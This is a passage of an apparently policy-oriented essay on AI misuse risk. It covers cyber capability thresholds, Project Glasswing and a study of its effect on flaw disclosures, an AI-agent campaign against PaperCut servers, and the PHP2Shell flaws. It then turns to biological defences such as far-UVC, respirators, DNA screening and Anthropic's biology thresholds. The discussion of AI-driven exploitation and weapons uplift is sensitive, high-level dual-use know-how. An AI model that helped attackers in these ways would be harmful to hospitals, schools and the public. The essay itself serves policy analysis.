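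Definitions in words avoid the ceiling, but people can disagree about what the words mean. Part of OpenAI's definition of its Critical level is that a model can carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when told only the goal. GPT-6 Astra did something very close to that on Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened. Irregular found that the same model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right, because Irregular may have used better-protected targets or a smaller budget. An official applying the definition would need to decide whose targets count as hardened.

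Saturated tests are also a problem for the marginal test, which only compares a new model with what attackers already have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent on Irregular's simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, but on Zero Energy, Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Anyone who relied only on the network attack scores could have argued that releasing Astra without safeguards would add little to what a model like Sol already offered.

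## What happened to software security after defenders got early access

In the tests of attack capability, the target stayed the same while the attacker improved. Project Glasswing is closer to a real contest, because for a few months in 2026 some defenders had a better hacking model than almost any attacker could get. If a head start helps defences mature, those defenders should have fixed more flaws and suffered fewer attacks.

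### Who got the model

Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. They could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws, and many had begun several weeks before the announcement. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also had access, and IBM joined in May. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use of the model and $4 million for open-source security groups.

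Chinese and Russian companies could not take part because Anthropic already refused to sell to them. Independent researchers could not take part either and had to keep working with public models. Many of them search companies' software for flaws to earn bug bounties, which are payments for each valid report.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new partners included companies in power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The hospital network in the example is too small for that, though a company that writes its software might have qualified. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations,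 researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while about 200 organisations had this model at the time.

### More flaws than anyone could fix

According to Anthropic, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. The figure counts flaws found, and each one remains a danger until someone confirms it is real, tells the software's maintainers, and writes, tests and publishes a fix, and users install it.

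Anthropic wrote in June that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, and that it would shift its support from finding them to these later steps. Many partners were also using the model to write patches. Others used it to check new code before release, which in the stock model reduces b, the number of new flaws that programmers add each month. Faster searching raises f, the share of flaws that defenders remove each month, much less if people still take as long to handle each report.

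### Comparing firms with and without access

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London tested what early access achieved. He used the international list that gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number and records when the number was reserved, when the flaw became public and whose product it affects. He added two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one from the security firm VulnCheck. His data cover about 177,000 flaws published since January 2024.

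He compared 13 firms that had Mythos Preview (the launch partners, IBM and Anthropic) with 267 Chinese firms, from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms make many of the same things, such as phones, routers and operating systems, and none could join Project Glasswing at any point. They still had AI models from Chinese developers, so the comparison measures what Mythos Preview added beyond weaker AI tools.

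His main equation, leaving out random error, is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws that a firm disclosed in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as size, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect all firms. Access is 1 in months when a firm had the model and 0 otherwise. β therefore measures how much more disclosures grew at firms with access than at the others. Mosk uses a logarithm because he assumes that, without the model, both groups' disclosures would have grown by the same percentage. If he didn't assume this, it would be hard to compare a large American firm with a small Chinese router maker.

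His estimate of β is 0.784, which means that disclosures rose by about 120 per cent.

| | Firms with access, before | Change compared with Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per firm per month | 29 | about 36 more |
| High-impact flaws per firm per month | 14 | about 23 more |
| Share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month | 1.4% | down 0.9 points |
| Share that attackers were already exploiting on publication | 1.2% | down 0.8 points |
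| Share that attackers exploited within three months | 1.7% | down 0.8 points, not statistically significant |

The median wait between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the extra flaws were not old reports the firms had held back. The average firm also published more flaws found by its own security team, up from about four per month before it had access to 32 per month afterwards.

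The model found more than memory errors, which are the easiest flaws for AI to find because a crash confirms them automatically. Disclosures of memory errors roughly doubled, but so did disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on whether a user may see a record. A model that understands what software is supposed to do can find flaws that memory-safe languages don't prevent.

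### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic chose some of the largest and best-staffed software makers in the world, and they might have diverged from Chinese firms anyway. Mosk checked this by rerunning the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect. Leaving out any one of the 13 firms changed the estimate only a little. China requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and a tightening of its disclosure rules in April would have looked like a success for Glasswing. Mosk found no sign of a tightening, and Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch.

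A harder problem is that Chinese firms could not use any leading American model, whereas the Glasswing firms could use all of them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, so some of the extra disclosures may come from models that any American company could buy.

Mosk's comparison with 26 large firms outside China is useful because those firms could buy the same public models. Compared with them, the increase was only about 40 per cent, and the evidence was weaker. The comparison ended in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. A few might also have been among the 40 unnamed organisations that had the model from the start, which would make the difference look smaller than it was. The gap with Chinese firms was also modest in April and May and grew over the summer, so the May cutoff explains some of the difference between 40 and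 120 per cent, but not necessarily all of it. The 40 per cent figure is more relevant to deciding whether to hold back a model, because it is closer to what the restricted model added beyond the public ones.

To measure how quickly firms fixed flaws, Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and notes the dates. Firms with access fixed these flaws no more slowly than other firms, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributors, whose security teams did not have the model, also shipped fixes as quickly as before, taking a median of one day.

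These figures cover only publicly disclosed flaws. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, a rate at which publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. Other partners were also involved, so the backlog may clear faster, but most of the 10,000 were still undisclosed in late May. Disclosed flaws could therefore be fixed at the usual speed while many others waited.

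### The same number of attacks

The fall in the share of flaws that attackers exploited does not show that the plan worked, because the share also falls when companies publish more flaws. Suppose the companies that write a hospital's software publish 500 flaws a month and attackers exploit seven of them, or 1.4 per cent. With better tools, the companies publish 1,100 a month, and attackers still exploit seven. The share falls to 0.6 per cent, but the hospital faces as many attacks as before.

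Mosk found that the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, before and after the launch. The number also did not change relative to the 26 large firms outside China. He attributes the lower share of exploited flaws to a rise in total disclosures, but calls this explanation "suggestive rather than established". Because the numbers are small, he can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

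When a flaw is published, attackers learn where to look. The number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, and an independent scoring system rated the extra flaws just as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones. But attackers did not take advantage of the extra flaws, at least within three months. The increase in disclosures from defenders with a strong model therefore seems not to have made users less safe.

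So far there is no evidence that early access made defenders safer. If they were finding flaws before attackers did, there should be fewer zero-days, but the 13 firms still had about four a month. Mosk thinks any reduction would come later, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. With so few each month, even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

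The result is also limited because attackers had nothing as good as Mythos Preview for almost all of the period it covers. Mosk's three-month figures stop with flaws published in May or June, and his one-month figures stop with those from August. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. By 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models had arrived, naming GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. Defenders' head start over people who rely on free models lasted about four months from the announcement.

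### Organisations that update slowly

Mosk could see when a company published a fix but not when anyone installed it. Microsoft published its fix 59 days before the WannaCry attack, but hospitals were still running unpatched machines when it hit. A program that doubles the number of fixes also gives hospitals twice as many to test and install.

Many organisations have no plan to install security updates quickly. In the UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 31 per cent of businesses reported a policy of installing them within 14 days in 2023, down from 43 per cent in 2021. These figures predate Mythos Preview, and some firms update quickly without a written policy, but hundreds of extra fixes a month are unlikely to have made the work easier. According to *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, buying "tech on the cheap" has left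 UK organisations exposed to AI that can uncover long-standing weaknesses.

Mosk cites research in which even flaws that attackers were already exploiting went without a patch for a median of 9 days, and an average of 34 days, after someone detected the attack. Users then take more time to install the patch.

Smaller software makers did get some help from outside researchers. Those who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code now had to compete with the firms' own AI-assisted teams. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. A researcher who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Part of the decline may have begun before April. But if the pattern is real, withholding the model pushed researchers towards software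 it had not searched, which is often what small organisations run.

When researchers find flaws in a smaller company's software, a hospital that uses it benefits only if the company can fix them and the hospital installs the fixes. Otherwise, more of the hospital's weak points are now public.

### The PaperCut campaign

On 31 August 2026 an attacker used AI agents against PaperCut, a program that schools, offices and other organisations use to manage printing. *Agents Gone Wild*, published nine days later by GreyNoise, a company that monitors attackers' internet traffic, describes how he prepared. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI to write exploits for two flaws. He built a small test network containing PaperCut and a server that manages user accounts, and attacked it until he could run his own code and collect passwords. Meanwhile he compiled lists of real targets with a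 service that scans the internet. He then sent hundreds of AI agents to attack them.

The agents compromised 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries, at one point breaking into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Markovic (2026) counts 395 victim organisations in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*. Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies, according to Ticong (2026) in *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*.

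Prompt patching and memory-safe software may not be enough to make defences mature. *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days* (Ahmed, 2026) classes both PaperCut flaws as zero-days, so a school that installed every patch on the day it came out might still have lost its server. PaperCut is also written in Java, a memory-safe language. One flaw let the attacker skip the login, and the other let the attacker abuse a Java feature for choosing which code to run. Like Log4Shell, neither was a memory error, so every victim would have met a rule requiring memory-safe software.

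Other precautions would have limited the damage however clever the attacker was. PaperCut's self-hosted versions normally run with the highest privileges on a Windows machine and connect to the organisation's system of user accounts, so an attacker who controls the print server is well placed to break into the organisation's other systems. A school could keep the server off the public internet or give it fewer privileges.

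The campaign began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, but that doesn't show which model the attacker used. GreyNoise had seen him using the same internet address against equipment from Palo Alto, Citrix and others since early July, before GLM-5.3 existed. The speed isn't completely new either, since WannaCry also spread from machine to machine without anyone choosing the victims. It is more worrying that AI helped with so much of the operation, from writing two exploits to rehearsing them.

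### PHP2Shell and "Black October"

In October, two flaws became public in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, including every site that runs on WordPress. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. In *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, Alspach (2026) quotes an estimate by the security company Wiz that 70 per cent of the internet was affected. PHP's developers had planned a coordinated announcement, but details leaked, and they released patches on 21 October.

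*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell to 17 October and reports that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. By the morning of 26 October, researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries.

The damage was far less than people feared. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, there were still no public reports that afternoon of a successful attack on a real organisation. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but these were on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew an earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

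Exploiting the flaws reliably on many differently configured servers was evidently hard but not impossible. The security firm Trail of Bits had built an exploit that its chief executive said worked against ordinary servers under normal load, but it did not publish the code. A determined attacker might have secretly built one too. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo expected new uses of the flaws to keep appearing for many months.

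It is also hard to say how much AI contributed to PHP2Shell, because details of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready, and a leak can give attackers an early start with or without AI. But PHP2Shell, like PaperCut, shows that attacks can begin before the fixed period for installing patches starts.

PHP2Shell was one of many serious flaws that became public that month, in products including the software development platform GitLab, and people began calling the month Black October. By November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Richard Horne, was warning of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne pointed to large technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in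 exploitation. In both the spring field data and the autumn news, disclosures rose much faster than known attacks.

### Whether searched code runs out of flaws

Under the stock model, whether defences can stay mature depends on how many vulnerabilities a better AI model finds in code that an earlier one has already searched. If it finds few, lasting maturity becomes plausible.

A simple way to estimate how many flaws remain in a program would be to borrow a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one model finds 100 flaws in a program. A newer model searches the same version and finds 80, including 60 that the first model also found. The estimated total is 100 × 80 / 60, or about 133. Between them the models have found 120, so about 13 remain. If only 10 of the 80 had been on the first list, the estimated total would be 800, with 630 still to find.

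The method assumes the two searches are independent. Models that learned from similar data probably find similar flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither model can recognise. Even so, a low overlap would be a clear sign that defenders still had many flaws to find.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of this kind for Firefox, the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) or curl, a widely used program for transferring data. These would be the natural places to look because they are among the most thoroughly searched open-source projects. The available evidence is indirect.

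- Mythos Preview found far more flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 had about two months earlier, but it may have searched more programs, or searched them for longer.
- The Glasswing firms' lead over Chinese firms was larger from June to September than in April and May. If their code had been running out of flaws, disclosures should have started to fall. But the firms had a backlog, so a flaw published in September may be one that the model found in April.
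- Outside researchers' reports about the Glasswing firms' code roughly tripled after the firms got the model, mostly thanks to people and teams whom nobody had credited with a flaw in 2024. A search that left little behind would have made their work harder. Some of these outsiders may have had access to Mythos Preview themselves, though, since Mosk counts other companies and AI laboratories as outsiders.
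- The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in October, according to Horne. Mosk's data contain about 18,000 kernel flaws over 34 months, or roughly 530 a month. The Linux Foundation had been a Glasswing partner for half a year by then.
- On 26 October, days after the emergency patches, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported a further serious flaw in PHP, at a time when security companies were pouring AI effort into that code. Mozilla, too, was still publishing fixes for serious Firefox flaws that autumn, and Ament and colleagues turned some of those fixes into working attacks.

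None of this evidence separates the effect of a better model from that of a longer search, or old flaws from those in newly written code. Each piece could have an innocent explanation, but together they make it unlikely that the first scans with Mythos Preview found nearly all the flaws in the software they covered. A readiness condition such as "the hospital's suppliers have scanned their code with the best model" would have been out of date within months, and officials could not have known how far out of date until they had the results of the next scan.

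### Would an open release in April have been "fine"?

The calm after GLM-5.3's release led some people to conclude that the restriction had been unnecessary. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been an open-weight model in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold and its parameters had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected incidents to increase in a way that would look like existing trends speeding up.

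After the October disclosures, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) returned to the warnings that Lambert had found exaggerated. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities could be severe. Lambert thought a third warning, from the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, was more reasonable. Mowshowitz had predicted chaos as attackers gained zero-days for nearly all software.

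Lambert largely stood by his argument on 30 October, but he was nervous about it and said he was not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software. But he still saw a difference between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and he thought the evidence fitted the first. The Firefox exploit illustrates this, because an attacker who has it must still get people to visit his website and then do something with their files.

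His argument doesn't account for the defenders' head start, though. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, after the Glasswing partners had spent at least four months finding and fixing flaws. If Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April, attackers would have had it on the day most defenders first heard of it. September may have been quiet because the ability was never very dangerous or because the head start worked, and we can't tell which from the events of the autumn. GLM-5.3 also scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index.

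Mosk found that attackers did not exploit more of the Glasswing firms' flaws when many more became public. This gives Lambert's view some support but doesn't settle the question. It suggests that attackers were short of time or people rather than flaws, but an open-weight model could ease that shortage by turning published flaws into attacks. The PaperCut attacker used AI to do this.

### Who gains more from wide access

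In July, before GLM-5.3 and the autumn attacks, the security researcher Joshua Saxe made a broader case for access. He argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restrictions mostly hurt defenders.

He thinks defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do. They outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation with traditional methods, as anyone who has paid for a security test knows, so AI helps them less. Defenders were already losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt AI.

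Saxe also thinks that restricting the best closed models does little to stop attackers. A criminal would be unwise to rely on a model whose developer can monitor him and cut him off, so he would take an open-weight model, remove its safety training and train it further for attacks. Meanwhile, the hospital's suppliers would be waiting for permission to use a better model. Saxe wants developers to give defenders wide access to closed models while watching closely for abuse, and American companies to release stronger open-weight models. If they do not, he fears that most organisations in democracies will end up running Chinese models on their servers.

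The results from Glasswing support the claim that defenders with a strong model find more flaws, but they come from 13 firms with some of the best security teams in the world. David Chismon, a senior technical official at the National Cyber Security Centre, thinks that most defenders are less free to use AI than attackers are. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his reasoning, which starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is a technical problem and defence a political one. An attacker can let an AI agent loose on a hospital's network without anyone's approval or concern for what it breaks, whereas the hospital has to avoid breaking things and so needs people to approve what its own agent does.

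Saxe and Chismon disagree less than this suggests. Saxe mainly recommends using AI to clear the security "debt" that lets attackers in: administration pages open to the internet, accounts without a second login step, outdated software, and users with too many privileges. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple methods such as using exposed passwords. A hospital with those weaknesses would be easy to attack with or without a frontier model. Fixing them would take staff and money that many hospitals don't have, and wide access to a better model doesn't directly provide either.

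The dispute is therefore mostly about how quickly ordinary organisations can turn access into repairs. If a hospital's suppliers would use a newly released model within weeks, delaying its release does them a lot of harm. But if they would take a year and attackers a month, the release mainly helps attackers until the year is up.

### Patching within hours

On 1 December 2026, after the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that lack basic protections. The agency added that such attacks would probably be detectable and that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation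 today.

The agency expects comparable abilities to reach open-weight models during 2027. It also considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

It first advises organisations to reduce what attackers can reach. They should disconnect anything that does not need internet access, and patch the rest within hours rather than days. They should replace or remove old internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that somebody may already have broken in. It also recommends stronger logins and backups that staff have tested.

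The change from days to hours is a real example of a fixed patching deadline going out of date. Cyber Essentials, the UK government's certificate for basic security, has long allowed organisations 14 days to install fixes for serious flaws. Officials set the same limit in the hospital example, where it lasted a year before free models made it out of date. In December 2026, an organisation could still meet the certificate's rule and miss the agency's new advice by nearly two weeks.

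The rest of the advice should stay useful for longer, because an attacker cannot exploit a print server he cannot reach, however good his model is. But the hospitals need some systems to be reachable from the internet, such as the one for booking appointments, and an attacker who steals a nurse's password may be able to reach the print server from inside the network.

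## Biological defences that do not depend on the attacker's skill

The National Cyber Security Centre's longest-lasting advice was to put systems where attackers cannot reach them. Physical barriers likewise keep germs from reaching people. A filter that stops particles of a certain size will stop them whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist using a highly capable AI model. If any defence against AI misuse can keep meeting a fixed condition, this kind probably can.

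The evidence for biological defences is weaker than for software defences because nobody can run a field test of a deliberate pandemic. Researchers rely instead on engineering calculations, cost estimates and expert judgement.

### Delay, Detect, Defend

Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a pandemic on their own. Kevin Esvelt is a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his subject was biological knowledge and materials rather than AI models. But his plan has the same shape as the plan to restrict AI:

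- Delay means limiting access to dangerous information and materials. Esvelt puts this first because threats of punishment don't work on people who want mass death.
- Detect means reading all the genetic material in a sample, without looking for any particular germ, to find whatever is spreading exponentially.
- Defend means keeping food, water, power, policing and healthcare running while the country eliminates the virus.

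Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Esvelt states when the delay could end. Reliable ways of containing pandemic viruses would have to exist throughout the world. This condition is demanding, but it isn't defined by what attackers can do.

### Filters, air and light

In an extreme case that Esvelt works through, a person sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus. A powered respirator, which blows filtered air into a mask, would cut this to between one and six units if it were in perfect condition and the wearer used it correctly.

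Respirators protect less in real use. US workplace rules assume that an ordinary rubber half-mask reduces exposure only tenfold, and that powered respirators reduce it between 25-fold and 1,000-fold, depending on the design. The same measles exposure would then fall to about 1,000 units with the half-mask and to 10 with the best powered model. Whether 10 units is safe depends on how contagious the virus is, so the defence isn't wholly independent of the attacker, but the reduction in exposure doesn't depend on how the virus was made.

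Protective equipment also has to be worn. Esvelt wants respirators that are comfortable, even stylish, and that leave the face visible, because essential workers have to trust them enough to go to work during a lethal pandemic. People have less reason to wear respirators against an infection that spreads unnoticed, as HIV did, so there he wants passive defences, which protect people who are not thinking about infection.

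Better ventilation is the familiar defence. Esvelt is more hopeful about germicidal light with a wavelength between 200 and 230 nanometres, often called far-UVC. It kills viruses and bacteria in the air, but proteins absorb it so strongly that it hardly gets past the outermost layer of the skin or the film of tears on the eye.

A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90 per cent of airborne germs. How long a lamp takes to deliver this dose depends mostly on how bright the safety rules allow it to be. In 2022 two expert bodies disagreed by a factor of about 20. The American one allowed skin 478 millijoules a day and the international one 23. If the air mixes evenly and people spend eight hours a day in the room, the times work out like this:

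| Method | Time to remove 90% of airborne germs |
|---|---|
| Ventilation, 2 air changes an hour | 69 minutes |
| Ventilation, 20 air changes an hour (an aircraft) | 7 minutes |
| Far-UVC at the international limit | 21 to 42 minutes |
| Far-UVC at the American limit | 1 to 2 minutes |

A committee's decision about skin exposure could therefore improve this defence more than a better lamp would. Esvelt thinks both limits are too cautious. One volunteer's skin showed only slight bronzing after receiving 18,000 millijoules, and hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no visible harm over 66 weeks of regular exposure. He accepts that the studies are few and wants laboratories around the world to repeat them.

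Protecting two people talking face to face is harder, because the virus can cross between them in about a second. At the American limit, the light removes only 2 to 4 per cent of it in that time. Esvelt suggests fixtures that brighten when somebody speaks or coughs, but the diodes they need would have to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete on price.

He also acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether far-UVC reduces infection in human populations. The closest evidence since then is discouraging. An Australian trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared rooms of four care homes (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025) found about a tenth fewer respiratory infections in its main comparison, a difference that could have been due to chance. The trial put no lamps in bedrooms, where residents also catch infections, so it is weak evidence about buildings with lamps in every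 room. It does suggest that how well lamps kill germs in a test chamber is a poor guide to how many infections they prevent.

### Vaccines, treatments and DNA orders

Vaccines and treatments usually work against one particular pathogen, so defenders can start only after they have identified it, and they have to start again for the next one. Speed therefore matters, as it does in patching software. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that the Omicron variant of Covid-19 infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it. Several governments and vaccine makers hope to produce a new vaccine in 100 days, which he argues would still be much too slow.

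Screening DNA orders is another defence that depends on what the attacker does. Laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and companies that screen check the customer's identity and whether the sequence matches a known hazard. Esvelt estimated that secure screening by every supplier could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. In 2022, though, members of an industry group screened orders voluntarily and at considerable expense.

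The software also has to recognise a hazard. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening tools missed many dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned. The toolmakers' patch caught most of them but not all. As in software security, each new technique needs a new fix, so a condition such as "every supplier screens its orders" could go out of date as the 14-day patching rule did.

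Government rules have also been unstable. The United States issued a screening framework for federally funded buyers in 2024. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Screening is probably still worth having, since it makes an attack harder for people with little skill. But it is a form of what Esvelt calls "delay", which a readiness condition is supposed to bring to an end.

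### A condition for 35 million workers

Respirators are the clearest example of an absolute threshold. Esvelt counts the people who would have to keep working for a society to survive a lethal pandemic. In the United States, workers in food, water, distribution, energy and policing make up 4.6 per cent of the population. Healthcare adds 5 per cent and critical manufacturing 0.6, for a total of just over 10 per cent, or about 35 million people. Using an official list of essential workers would raise the total to 16.5 per cent, but that list includes financial services, whose staff can mostly work from home.

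A full condition needs more than a headcount. Only the first line of this example uses Esvelt's number, and the others are invented:

| What officials would fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Who is protected | 35 million essential workers |
| How well | At least a 1,000-fold cut in exposure for an untrained wearer |
| How soon | A respirator in each worker's hands within three days of a warning |
| For how long | Filters and spare parts for 12 months without imports |

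Officials could check these defences by counting the respirators, testing a sample on ordinary people and holding a delivery drill. A later, stronger AI model would not change the number of workers or the size of a filter's pores.

The condition would still need maintenance, because rubber degrades and workers change jobs. It also depends on a judgement about the worst pathogen the equipment has to stop. Esvelt's answer is to design for an opponent who is cleverer and richer than the defender, lives in the future and has already studied the defences, a rule that Huie quotes approvingly in *AI and bio-terrorism*. This builds an allowance for attackers' progress into the design, so officials don't have to revise it with every new AI model, though nobody can prove that the allowance is big enough.

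The cost also depends on the standard chosen. Rubber half-masks sell for roughly $30, so 35 million would cost about $1 billion, but they fail the 1,000-fold test. Powered respirators often cost $1,000 or more, and at that price 35 million would cost at least $35 billion before filters. In 2022 Esvelt thought that no cheap, comfortable version good enough for the worst case existed, but that making one probably required no fundamental advance. A government short of money would be tempted to buy the half-masks and loosen the requirement in the second line of the table.

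### Anthropic's two thresholds for biology

Anthropic has two fixed thresholds for biology, which, like OpenAI's levels, are defined by what the model can do. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back projects to make novel weapons.

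In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with some uncertainty, and on Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Anthropic also treats its cheaper Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1.

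Mythos 5.2 followed in November, again below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on a stand-in task involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly misjudged how new its ideas were and which technical details mattered.

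Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but objects to the method. The numbers rise with each model, and Anthropic decides whether they have risen enough without having explained what result would cross the line. He doubts that this process would catch a sudden jump in advance.

The wording of the CB-2 threshold has also changed, and even a threshold that is absolute in form can shift when its owner rewrites it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that CB-2 used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer text, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it sounds like a higher bar, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among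 the changes to its policy.

Both thresholds measure the model, so a country that met the whole respirator condition would not by itself change how Anthropic treats a model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. An update in August reduced these interventions by about 85 per cent. Anthropic presented the update as a way to stop blocking harmless questions, and public defences played no part in it.

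### A trial with 153 novices

The urgency of these defences depends on how much AI helps people do laboratory work, which takes more than knowing what to do. The best public evidence is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

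Participants worked alone on five tasks, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive, that together resemble the laboratory work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
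| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could not have detected a modest effect. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The fairest reading is that AI did help, but only a little, and probably made success less than three times as likely.

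The participants' own ratings are consistent with this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People with AI rated its help lower at the end than in the second week, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

The trial used mid-2025 models, several generations older than the ones Anthropic judged in late 2026. It is weak evidence about what Mythos 5.2 could do for a novice and none about what Mythos 5.2 could do for an expert. The trial may be better evidence about open-weight models. If these trail the leading models in biology by about as much as they do in hacking, which nobody has shown, then models like those in the trial have been available to everyone since around the start of 2026.

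Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Some of that help is now probably outside the companies' control. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, 2026). A developer can block skilled users like these only while they are using a model it hosts.

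### Building once

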